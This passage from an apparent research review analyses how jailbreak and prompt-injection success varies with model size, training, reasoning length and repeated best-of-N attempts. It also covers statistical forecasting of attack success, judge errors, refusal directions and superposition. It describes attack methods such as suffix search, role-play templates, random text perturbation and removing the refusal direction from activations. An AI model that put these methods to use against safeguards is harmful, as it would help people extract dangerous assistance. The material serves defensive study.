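| Gradient-based search for a suffix | 99% | 81% | 73% |
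| Rewriting by another language model | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates, such as role-play | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests. This rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the suffix search, but only 2.8-fold for templates. Most of the 20-fold increase arises because the search runs the target model many times at each step, and a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run. The success rates are therefore a better guide to whether larger models are more resistant, and they show a clear improvement only against the suffix search.

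Training could matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Tulu 3 at four stages of training, with 8 billion parameters at every stage. Templates succeeded on every request before safety training and on 50% after the model learned from example answers. Training on preferences between answers then raised success to 67%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%.

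Safety training also protected against some attacks better than others. One 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had received extra reinforcement learning against adversarial requests in natural language. Rewriting succeeded less often against this version than against the original (75% versus 98%), but suffix search succeeded more often (67% versus 36%). Together with the plateau that Fu and colleagues found, this suggests that resisting suffixes and resisting rewritten requests are partly separate skills. Most theorems about adversarial training fix the set of allowed changes in advance, so a guarantee for one set needn't apply to another.

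### Whether bigger models are safer

Two studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give a theory of in-context regression under adversarial distribution shift. The attacker can move the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ, and the error is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where d is the number of features, N the number of examples in the prompt, and m the size of an *attention head*, one of the parallel units that combine information between tokens. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The largest shift that the model can safely withstand therefore grows at least as fast as √m, so a fourfold increase in m should double it.

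Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with a proof assistant, but the improvement with size still rests largely on an assumption about how the model's sensitivity changes with the size of its heads. The factor √(d/m) comes from this assumption. They also assume that the model performs ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights, but the formula for ridge regression doesn't contain m.

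On synthetic tasks with m ranging from 4 to 1,024, the safe shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5, even though the researchers had deliberately broken some of the theory's conditions. At that rate, quadrupling m would multiply the safe shift by 1.87, compared with the predicted 2.

They also tested 21 language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. As a substitute for the theory's attack, they flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. This share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.51 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which has twice the m. That is an increase of 16%, whereas scaling with the square root of m implies 41%.

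The version with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 7 billion, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model having more layers. But in another family, a model with 24 layers did worse than one with 12 layers and heads of the same size. Across all 21 models, those that were more accurate on unaltered prompts also tended to tolerate more wrong labels, with a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and the safe share.

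Some of the reported shares of wrong labels exceed one half. A model that learned the task only from its examples would get the task backwards once most labels were wrong, so these models must have relied partly on what they had learned in earlier training. This is a sensible way to resist bad examples, but it isn't the ridge regression that the theory describes. The results from real models support the broad direction of the prediction but offer little evidence for the square root it contains.

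Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each and found that size didn't significantly predict robustness. Attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

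Its measurements were also uncertain. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 18.4% when a language model judged the answers, and 40.8% when a rule searched them for refusal phrases. The rule missed many refusals because it didn't recognize curly apostrophes. The judging model was the largest of the seven models under test, and Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet validated it against human judgements. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral had a rate of 62%, twice that of the smallest model. This doesn't refute a benefit from size, but it shows that size alone is a poor way to rank models from different developers.

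Results on prompt injection are similarly mixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), the larger models were more robust within the Llama and Gemma families. For Llama, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time against the larger model and 29.9% against the smaller one. Within Qwen2.5, the larger model was less robust, with a success rate of 25.7% at 32 billion parameters compared with 20.9% at 14 billion. A newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had the lowest rate of the three Qwen models, 10.4%, so improvements between generations may matter more than size.

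*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a difficult science test and attack success, which was not statistically significant. Within the Claude family, more capable models did better, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Model family and training method predicted robustness better than capability did. These comparisons support the explanation that size helps mainly by making good safety training more effective.

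### More computation per answer

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Experiments from 2025 suggest that this often helps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the success rate of many attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models fell towards zero as the models used more computation, even without adversarial training for those tasks. There were important exceptions. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public red-teaming competition, some model variants with added reasoning were no more robust than those without it.

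The theorems about parameters and training data don't cover how much computation a model uses per answer. Li and colleagues' result comes closest, since each extra layer acts as another step of learning from the prompt. By analogy, the result would suggest that more reasoning steps improve robustness, but it assumes the attacker can influence only the prompt.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning makes openly available models more robust when attackers have no access to the reasoning. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust in all three settings tested. Longer reasoning probably gives the attacker more places to interfere and the model more chances to write something harmful.

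*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) examined a related attack, in which researchers inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into the model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family resisted the attack best, contrary to the common hope that larger models are more robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then recognize them and apply its safety instructions. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most. Experiments on vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training supported this prediction. If it also holds for text jailbreaks, longer reasoning will add to the effect of adversarial training but won't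 replace it.

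## Statistical models of repeated attempts

Attackers can also use more computation, most simply by repeating the same request. Statistical models of repeated attempts describe how often a language model fails without explaining why. This has let researchers make numerical forecasts and check them.

### The reported power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With the random changes, it complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied at least once with 56% of the requests within 500 attempts with random changes, about 22 times the rate for repeating the unaltered requests.

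For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = cN^(−b)

where c sets the starting level and b the speed of the decline. The exponent b was similar for many models, while c varied a lot. A power law through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has b = 0.28. It implies a success rate of 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

Hughes and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after about ten times as many. The average error across text, image and audio attacks was 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final attack success rate, and success against GPT-4o was already rising slightly faster than a power law predicts. These models date from 2024, so their success rates are outdated, but researchers still disagree about the shape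 of the curve.

### How exponentials average to a power law

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts at a request fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that in the data from Hughes and colleagues, this probability did fall exponentially for individual requests, and only the average over requests followed a power law.

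Their explanation is that requests differ greatly in difficulty. The easy ones give way early, so later attempts face a harder and harder remainder. The *Beta distribution* makes this easy to calculate. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

where a smaller α puts more requests close to p = 0. To find the share of requests that still hold after N attempts, one averages (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the average has an exact formula:

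share still holding = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second factor is close to N^(−α), so the share that has resisted all N attempts falls as a power law with exponent α. When that share is small, it is almost equal to −log(ASR), which gives the curve that Hughes and colleagues reported.

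Suppose the single-attempt success rates across requests follow a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5. The average rate is 5%, but a third of requests have rates below 1%. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has still not succeeded on 29% of them, compared with 0.6% if every request had a rate of exactly 5%. The average single-attempt rate is 0.45% among the requests that survive 100 attempts and 0.05% among those that survive 1,000. Even after 10,000 attempts, 3% of requests survive. Putting an average rate into the formula for a single request can therefore greatly overstate how quickly an attacker will succeed across a set of requests.

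Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of single-attempt rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). With b = 0.5, for example, a tenth as many requests have rates below 0.01% as below 1%. The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve.

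This also explains why success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the allowed attempts, so the model had no tail of very hard requests. Both the power law and this exception were already known, so this part of their work is an explanation after the fact. They also proposed a new way to estimate the exponent, using the distribution of single-attempt success rates instead of the success curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold.

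### Forecasts from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta model into a forecasting method. They make n attempts at each request, estimate α from the numbers of successes, and extend the curve from the last measured point:

ASR after N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

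In the example above, 29% of requests hold after 100 attempts, so the formula predicts that 0.29 × √0.1, or about 9.2%, will hold after 1,000. The exact answer is 9.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of attack: random changes to the text, suffixes from a trained generator, and rewriting by another language model. Two automated judges scored the answers, which made 12 combinations of model, attack and judge. For each, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, then used random samples of 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

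The baseline does badly because it puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the observed rate is zero, so the baseline predicts that every further attempt will fail too. The Beta model instead uses the other requests to estimate how many of the requests with an observed rate of zero have a small but positive true rate.

Five of the 12 combinations ended with success rates above 98%, which are fairly easy to forecast, and this lowered the average error. On the other seven, the Beta forecast was off by 2.3 percentage points on average and the baseline by 17.2. The worst Beta forecast was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, as they had been for Hughes and colleagues.

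The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so some attacks gain much more from repetition than others. If 29% of requests still resist an attack after 100 attempts, reducing that share to 5% takes about 3,400 attempts in total when α is 0.5, but about 580 when α is 1. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as fast growth, which contradicts their formula. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than generated suffixes on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

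The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which some share of requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off below 100%. The two versions are hard to distinguish from a sample of 100 attempts. A request with a success rate of one in 100,000 would show no success in 99.9% of such samples, so it would almost always look the same as a request that can never succeed. Yet an attacker who made a million attempts at it would almost certainly succeed.

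### From polynomial to exponential growth

Some attacks do not leave such a tail of hard requests. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied attacks that add an optimized string to a request and then sample many answers. Without the string, the share of requests for which every attempt failed usually fell as a power law in the number of samples, but adding the string could make the decline exponential.

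Their theorem explains both cases by looking at the safest requests. Let P be the probability that one answer to a request is safe, which varies between requests. Suppose that P can come arbitrarily close to some maximum e^(−μ) but can't exceed it, and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of that maximum is about Cε^ν. Then, after a large number k of samples,

share still holding ≈ C × Γ(ν + 1) × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

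If each answer to a request is safe with probability P, all k answers are safe with probability P^k. When k is large, P^k is tiny unless P is very close to its maximum, so only requests with P within a relative distance of about 1/k of that maximum still matter. Their share is proportional to k^(−ν). Their P^k also includes a factor of e^(−μk), because even the safest request has some chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt.

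If the maximum is 1, then μ is zero and only the power law remains, as in the result of Schaeffer and colleagues. If the maximum is below 1, the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the earlier Beta example, an attack that multiplies the safe probability of every request by 0.99 lowers the share that holds after 100 attempts from 29% to 11%, and the share that holds after 1,000 attempts from 9.6% to about four in a million.

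In the experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. Halder and colleagues suggest that the curve's shape depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends across models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, several attack methods and two sets of harmful requests.

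Halder and colleagues use a *spin glass* to explain why an added string would lower the maximum safe probability, which the theorem doesn't explain. A spin glass is a model from physics in which many two-valued units interact with random strengths. Each possible answer is a string of +1s and −1s, and the prompt determines the interactions. Every string has an energy, and strings with lower energy are more probable. At low temperature, most of the probability lies in clusters of similar strings, and the researchers label some of the largest clusters unsafe.

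In this model, an injected prompt acts like a magnetic field that favours strings near the centres of the unsafe clusters. Short injected prompts correspond to a weak field, under which some prompts remain almost perfectly safe and the power law still holds. Long ones correspond to a strong field, which gives every prompt a minimum probability of an unsafe answer, so success grows exponentially.

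The spin glass therefore offers a possible explanation for the upper limit on safety and predicts the direction of prompt length's effect. It doesn't make the forecasts more precise, because μ and ν still have to come from measurements. It also doesn't closely resemble a real language model, which writes tokens in order from a large vocabulary. Any mechanism that gives the same distribution of safe probabilities near the maximum would produce the same curves, so the measured curves support the simpler argument more than they support the spin glass.

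### A model with barriers

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that neither the power law nor the change to exponential growth is a real property of the language models. His alternative treats a jailbreak as the crossing of a barrier. For one altered version of a request, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − B/T)

with a cap at 1. T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the language model chooses its tokens. The part of the barrier called A is the same for every version of a request, while B differs between versions. The model assumes that A follows a bell curve across requests and that B follows an exponential distribution, whose rate also varies between requests. Five numbers describe everything: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of the logarithm of that rate, and the correlation between the two. The physical picture also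 assumes that a single direction in the network's internal space separates safe from unsafe text.

Averaging over versions gives each request a single-attempt success rate of e^(−E), where the total barrier E follows roughly a bell curve across requests. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts is the average of exp(−N e^(−E)). For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, E has a fitted mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request succeeds in 1.2% of attempts, a request one standard deviation harder in 0.2%, and one two standard deviations harder in 0.04%.

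Very hard requests are rarer under a bell curve for E than under a Beta distribution. So as the number of attempts N grows, the share of requests that have withstood every attempt falls faster and faster relative to any fixed power law. The exponent at each point of the curve rises roughly in proportion to log N.

Instruction tuning appears to be the source of the hard requests. Before tuning, the same Qwen model had a fitted average E of only 0.72, so a typical attempt succeeded about half the time, and the standard deviation was 0.32. Tuning made the typical request much harder and made difficulty vary far more between requests.

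Biroli tested the forecast on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 harmful requests. He fitted the five parameters to 100 altered versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would still be unsuccessful after up to 10,000 versions. The typical error in the base-10 logarithm of that share was 0.09 for both models, a factor of about 1.2. The Beta law had errors of 0.22 and 0.29, or factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two laws differed in accuracy only after about 300 attempts.

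This test is harder than tenfold extrapolation in one respect, but easier in that the fit had more data. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, so the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the 10,000 attempts it predicted. That is enough to measure directly many rates that a sample of 100 answers would record as zero. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the barrier model would predict better than the Beta law when fitted to only 100 answers per request, the number Feng and colleagues used.

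In another test, Biroli fitted the statistical model to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. With the stricter of his automated labels, the errors were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. With the most lenient labels, the forecast for the smaller Qwen model was poor, with an error of 0.46, though the Beta law's error was 0.59. Most of the experiments added random noise to the vectors that represent the request, which requires access to the language model's internals. The same form of statistical model also fitted an attack that randomly changed letters, but with different values for its five parameters.

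### The temperature test

The barrier model predicts how the success rate changes with temperature, which the power law and the Beta law don't include. Lowering the temperature T raises the part of the barrier that comes from B but leaves A unchanged. Suppose A is 1.81 and B is 2. At a temperature of 1, the success rate is e^(−3.81), or 2.2%. At a temperature of 0.5, it should fall to e^(−5.81), or 0.3%. If the whole barrier depended on temperature, the rate would fall to 0.05%.

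Biroli fitted A at a temperature of 1 and predicted success at four other temperatures, using 100 requests and the smaller Qwen model. Keeping A fixed reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5 compared with making the whole barrier depend on temperature. He compared his model only with a simpler version of it, and other formulas might predict success equally well. But he tested it at temperatures outside the fit, where a wrong division between A and B would have produced visible errors. Few theories applied to jailbreaks have passed such a test.

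### Why the curves disagree

Biroli argues against the power law because the measured exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, N, and doesn't level off. For the larger Qwen model, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A rise at small N alone would be weak evidence against the power law, since the exponent under the Beta law also rises gradually before levelling off. In the example with α = 0.5, it is 0.26 after ten attempts, 0.46 after 100 and 0.495 after 1,000.

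A slowly rising exponent would also explain why the earlier forecasts worked fairly well but tended to be too low. The exponent changes little over a tenfold range, so a power law is a good approximation. But because the exponent still rises slightly, extrapolating with a fixed exponent underestimates the final success rate.

Biroli argues that the exponential regime can result from the finite size of the test set. For each request, the probability that the model has resisted every attempt falls exponentially as attempts increase. Once the model has given in to all but the hardest request, the average depends on that request alone, so it falls exponentially too. This would happen even if the average over all possible requests never became exponential. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the change to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, as expected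 if the size of the set causes it.

That doesn't refute the theorem of Halder and colleagues, which is correct whenever its assumption about the maximum safe probability holds. It is still unclear whether optimized attacks create a maximum below 1. Halder and colleagues found exponential growth with attacks that search for an effective string, which Biroli's framework excludes, so both accounts could be right about different attacks.

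A much larger test set would distinguish the three models, because they make different predictions about its hardest request. The table compares a set of 400 requests with one of 40,000 drawn from the same source.

| Model | Share still holding after many attempts | Lowest single-attempt rate when the set grows from 400 to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta law with α = 0.5 | Power law with a fixed exponent | Falls about 10,000-fold |
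| Maximum safe probability below 1 | Exponential | Stays close to a fixed minimum |
| Barrier model with the values for the larger Qwen model | Power law with a rising exponent | Falls about ninefold |

Measuring such low rates by ordinary sampling would take a huge number of attempts. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will include no successes 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They create unsafe versions of the target model, which give harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference between the probabilities that these versions and the original assign to each answer. They could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and the method generally matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.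 Using it on the requests that models resist longest could show whether their success rates have a minimum.

### What the judges count

Errors by the automated judge can also create an exponential curve. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, every request appears to succeed at least 1% of the time, so the maximum probability of a safe answer appears to be 0.99. Biroli found a similar problem in his own results, which he scored with a judge called Granite Guardian. For the 20 hardest requests on the smaller Qwen model, he read a sample of answers that Granite Guardian had flagged but a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, had passed. Only 2 of the 97 answers were harmful. Judge error therefore accounted for most of the apparent success rate on those requests, and likewise for the point at which the curve became exponential.

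A constant error rate in the judge can't fully explain the results of Halder and colleagues, because they found power laws without injected strings and exponential growth with them. But injected strings can make answers stranger, and a judge might wrongly flag strange answers more often. Researchers could test this by reading a sample of the flagged answers to the hardest requests.

Biroli's wider audit covered 500 answers, which he labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts. He agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, however, Granite Guardian caught 85% and the HarmBench classifier only 30%. He also found that 3 of 96 answers that both judges had passed were harmful. The sample is small, but if the same rate held across the 3.8 million answers that the judges passed in this experiment,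 about 120,000 of them would be harmful, roughly four times as many as the judges caught.

The choice of judge changes the forecast success rates much more than the shape of the forecast curve. For the smaller Qwen model, the typical single-attempt success rate is 4.6% with Granite Guardian's labels, 0.15% with the HarmBench classifier's and 0.05% if both judges must agree. With all three sets of labels, the barrier model predicted the curve to within 0.02 to 0.09 on the logarithmic scale. In Feng and colleagues' results, random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate after 1,000 attempts of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, a difference several times larger than their average forecast error. An accurate forecast of what a judge will flag may therefore be a poor estimate of how much harmful help an attacker would get.

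Checking answers by hand can also distort the curve. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the judge reported success, then reviewed the flagged answers themselves. If they rejected an answer, they counted the request as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off.

### Where the forecasts apply

Biroli measured open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues tested one model of similar size and one small commercial model. All of these are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, whose single-attempt rates may be too low to estimate from a few hundred samples. The fitted numbers also apply only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests, so a developer who changes any of these has to measure again. When Biroli changed only the amount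 of noise in the attack, the typical single-attempt rate on the smaller Qwen model ranged from about 0.1% to 5%.

All the models assume that attempts are independent, so they don't cover adaptive attackers, who use each refusal to choose the next attempt. They also assume that the defence never changes. Blocking an account after 50 suspicious requests ends the curve at 50 attempts for that account, and patching the model changes p for everyone. When an attacker only repeats random variations against an unchanged model, a forecast over a tenfold range has usually been accurate to within a few percentage points, as scored by the same judge.

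## Measurements inside the network: linear directions, superposition and transfer

Some theories, unlike most statistical forecasts, propose a mechanism inside the model. Researchers can look for it in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A pattern in the activations may accompany successful attacks without causing them, so the most informative experiments change the pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

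### A direction for refusal

The linear account of adversarial examples requires an internal score that separates answering from refusing. A direction in activation space gives such a score when used as the weights of a linear classifier. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in several open chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely lost the ability to refuse when the researchers removed this one direction from the activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

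Those models are now several generations old. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result from November 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts also expressed a harmful intent. Weakening one internal feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

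Both experiments are interventions, so they are good evidence that these networks really use such a score. This is one of the conditions for applying the linear account to language models. The experiments don't test the others, because the researchers changed the activations directly and a user can only change the text. In particular, they leave open whether the effects of separate tokens add up, as the ε√d growth requires. (Biroli's barrier model also assumes a single safety direction.)

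### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal has more structure. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that many directions, which together form a cone in several dimensions, can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

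*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for refusals on safety or policy grounds were closer to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features that produce refusal, alongside more specific features that shape its style. Removing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

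An intervention along one direction can thus control most of a behaviour even if the network represents that behaviour in several dimensions. One dimension may be enough for a rough theory of how attacks work, but a defence that monitors or protects only one direction is riskier because an attack could work through the others.

### Whether attacks share a mechanism

If every jailbreak worked by lowering the same linear score, a detector trained on some types of jailbreak should also work on new types. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* using *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. They report 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 types of attack on 300 harmful requests, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. The probes had to use the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed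 against one of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

On attack types that had appeared in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. For each of the ten most successful attack types, Kirch and colleagues then trained probes without that type and tested them on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79% across models and kinds of probe, compared with 50% for guessing. Non-linear probes had no clear advantage, as the linear probes and both kinds of non-linear probe averaged between 57% and 61% over the five models.

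These are correlations, and a low score could have several causes. The new attack may work through different features, as Kirch and colleagues conclude. Or it may shift all the activations past the probe's threshold, so that the probe misclassifies most attempts even though its direction still separates successes from failures. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Kirch and colleagues also note that universal features might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

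They then used the probes to guide changes to the activations. Without these changes, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

| Probe used to guide the change | Compliance after a change meant to raise it | Compliance after a change meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Non-linear, small transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 41.0% | 4.8% |

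Kirch and colleagues infer that models encode the features behind jailbreaks non-linearly. The last row supports this, but the transformer probes were also non-linear and had about as little effect as the linear ones. Kirch and colleagues also applied the change as a single fixed shift for linear probes but as repeated small adjustments for the others, which may explain some of the advantage in the last row.

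An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found more in common between attacks. It found a direction for each of several jailbreak types and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Intervening with the direction from one type often made a model refuse jailbreaks of other types, most reliably on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

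The two findings are compatible. With a similarity of 0.5, a push along one direction moves the activations half as far along the other, and a researcher can compensate by pushing harder. A probe can't compensate in this way, and three-quarters of the second direction's squared length comes from the component perpendicular to the first. The linear account therefore describes a partly shared final step towards refusal or compliance, but it is much less reliable in describing how different attacks reach that step, so a defender can't assume that a detector for known attacks will catch new ones.

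### Why overlapping features are easy to attack

The linear account assumes that many small changes can add up but doesn't explain why a trained network would be sensitive to so many irrelevant ones. *Superposition*, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions, is one possible reason. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

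x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the features outnumber the dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so an active feature slightly activates others. When features are rarely active, this interference seldom matters, and the ReLU and the offsets remove much of it. The network then does better by storing many overlapping features than a few separate ones.

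With five equally important features and two dimensions, for example, the network can arrange the directions as a pentagon. Before the ReLU and the offset, the reconstruction of the first feature is about

x₁ + 0.31(x₂ + x₅) − 0.81(x₃ + x₄)

Most of these terms are zero on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly raise x₁, x₂ and x₅ and lower x₃ and x₄. If each feature had its own dimension, an attacker who could move the input by a distance ε would change the reconstruction of the first feature by at most ε. In the pentagon, the maximum change is √(5/2)ε, or about 1.58ε. More generally, for n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the maximum is √(n/m)ε, so the largest squared error grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

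Elhage and colleagues measured much the same relationship. Under attacks limited to a tenth of the average input norm, vulnerability increased more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Unlike the vulnerability from too few training examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied, this weakness can persist with unlimited data, because overlapping directions can remain the best way to store rarely active features.

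Superposition would also explain why making a network more robust can reduce its accuracy, since a network that avoids interference has to store fewer features. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

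### Tests in toy models and image networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often the features were active in the data, which changes the amount of superposition. With the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a gradient-based attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dropped where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so vulnerability depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

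Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced their number of features per dimension. But the networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so adversarial training must have changed something else too.

Nobody knows the complete list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few learned features at a time. Its errors were smaller on versions of ResNet18 with stronger adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might also make activations easier to rebuild for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis couldn't reduce superposition directly and see whether robustness improved, so the experiment doesn't establish that superposition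 makes ResNet18 vulnerable.

A strong attack on ResNet18 activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary images did, as expected if the attack exploited interference. A one-step attack of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues introduced left the number almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can increase with adversarial training, especially on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity.

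Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. Their artificial task gives evidence for k classes and asks which class has the most. A linear network has to pass this evidence through m dimensions. The most effective small attack that turns class j into class k is proportional to

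Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where Wₑ compresses the input and the w's are the directions from which the network computes the class scores. Attacks found by a standard search matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula gives the best attack whether or not the features overlap.

The comparison between different widths is more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily reduced robust accuracy. Superposition is therefore sufficient to cause vulnerability in this task, though Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary.

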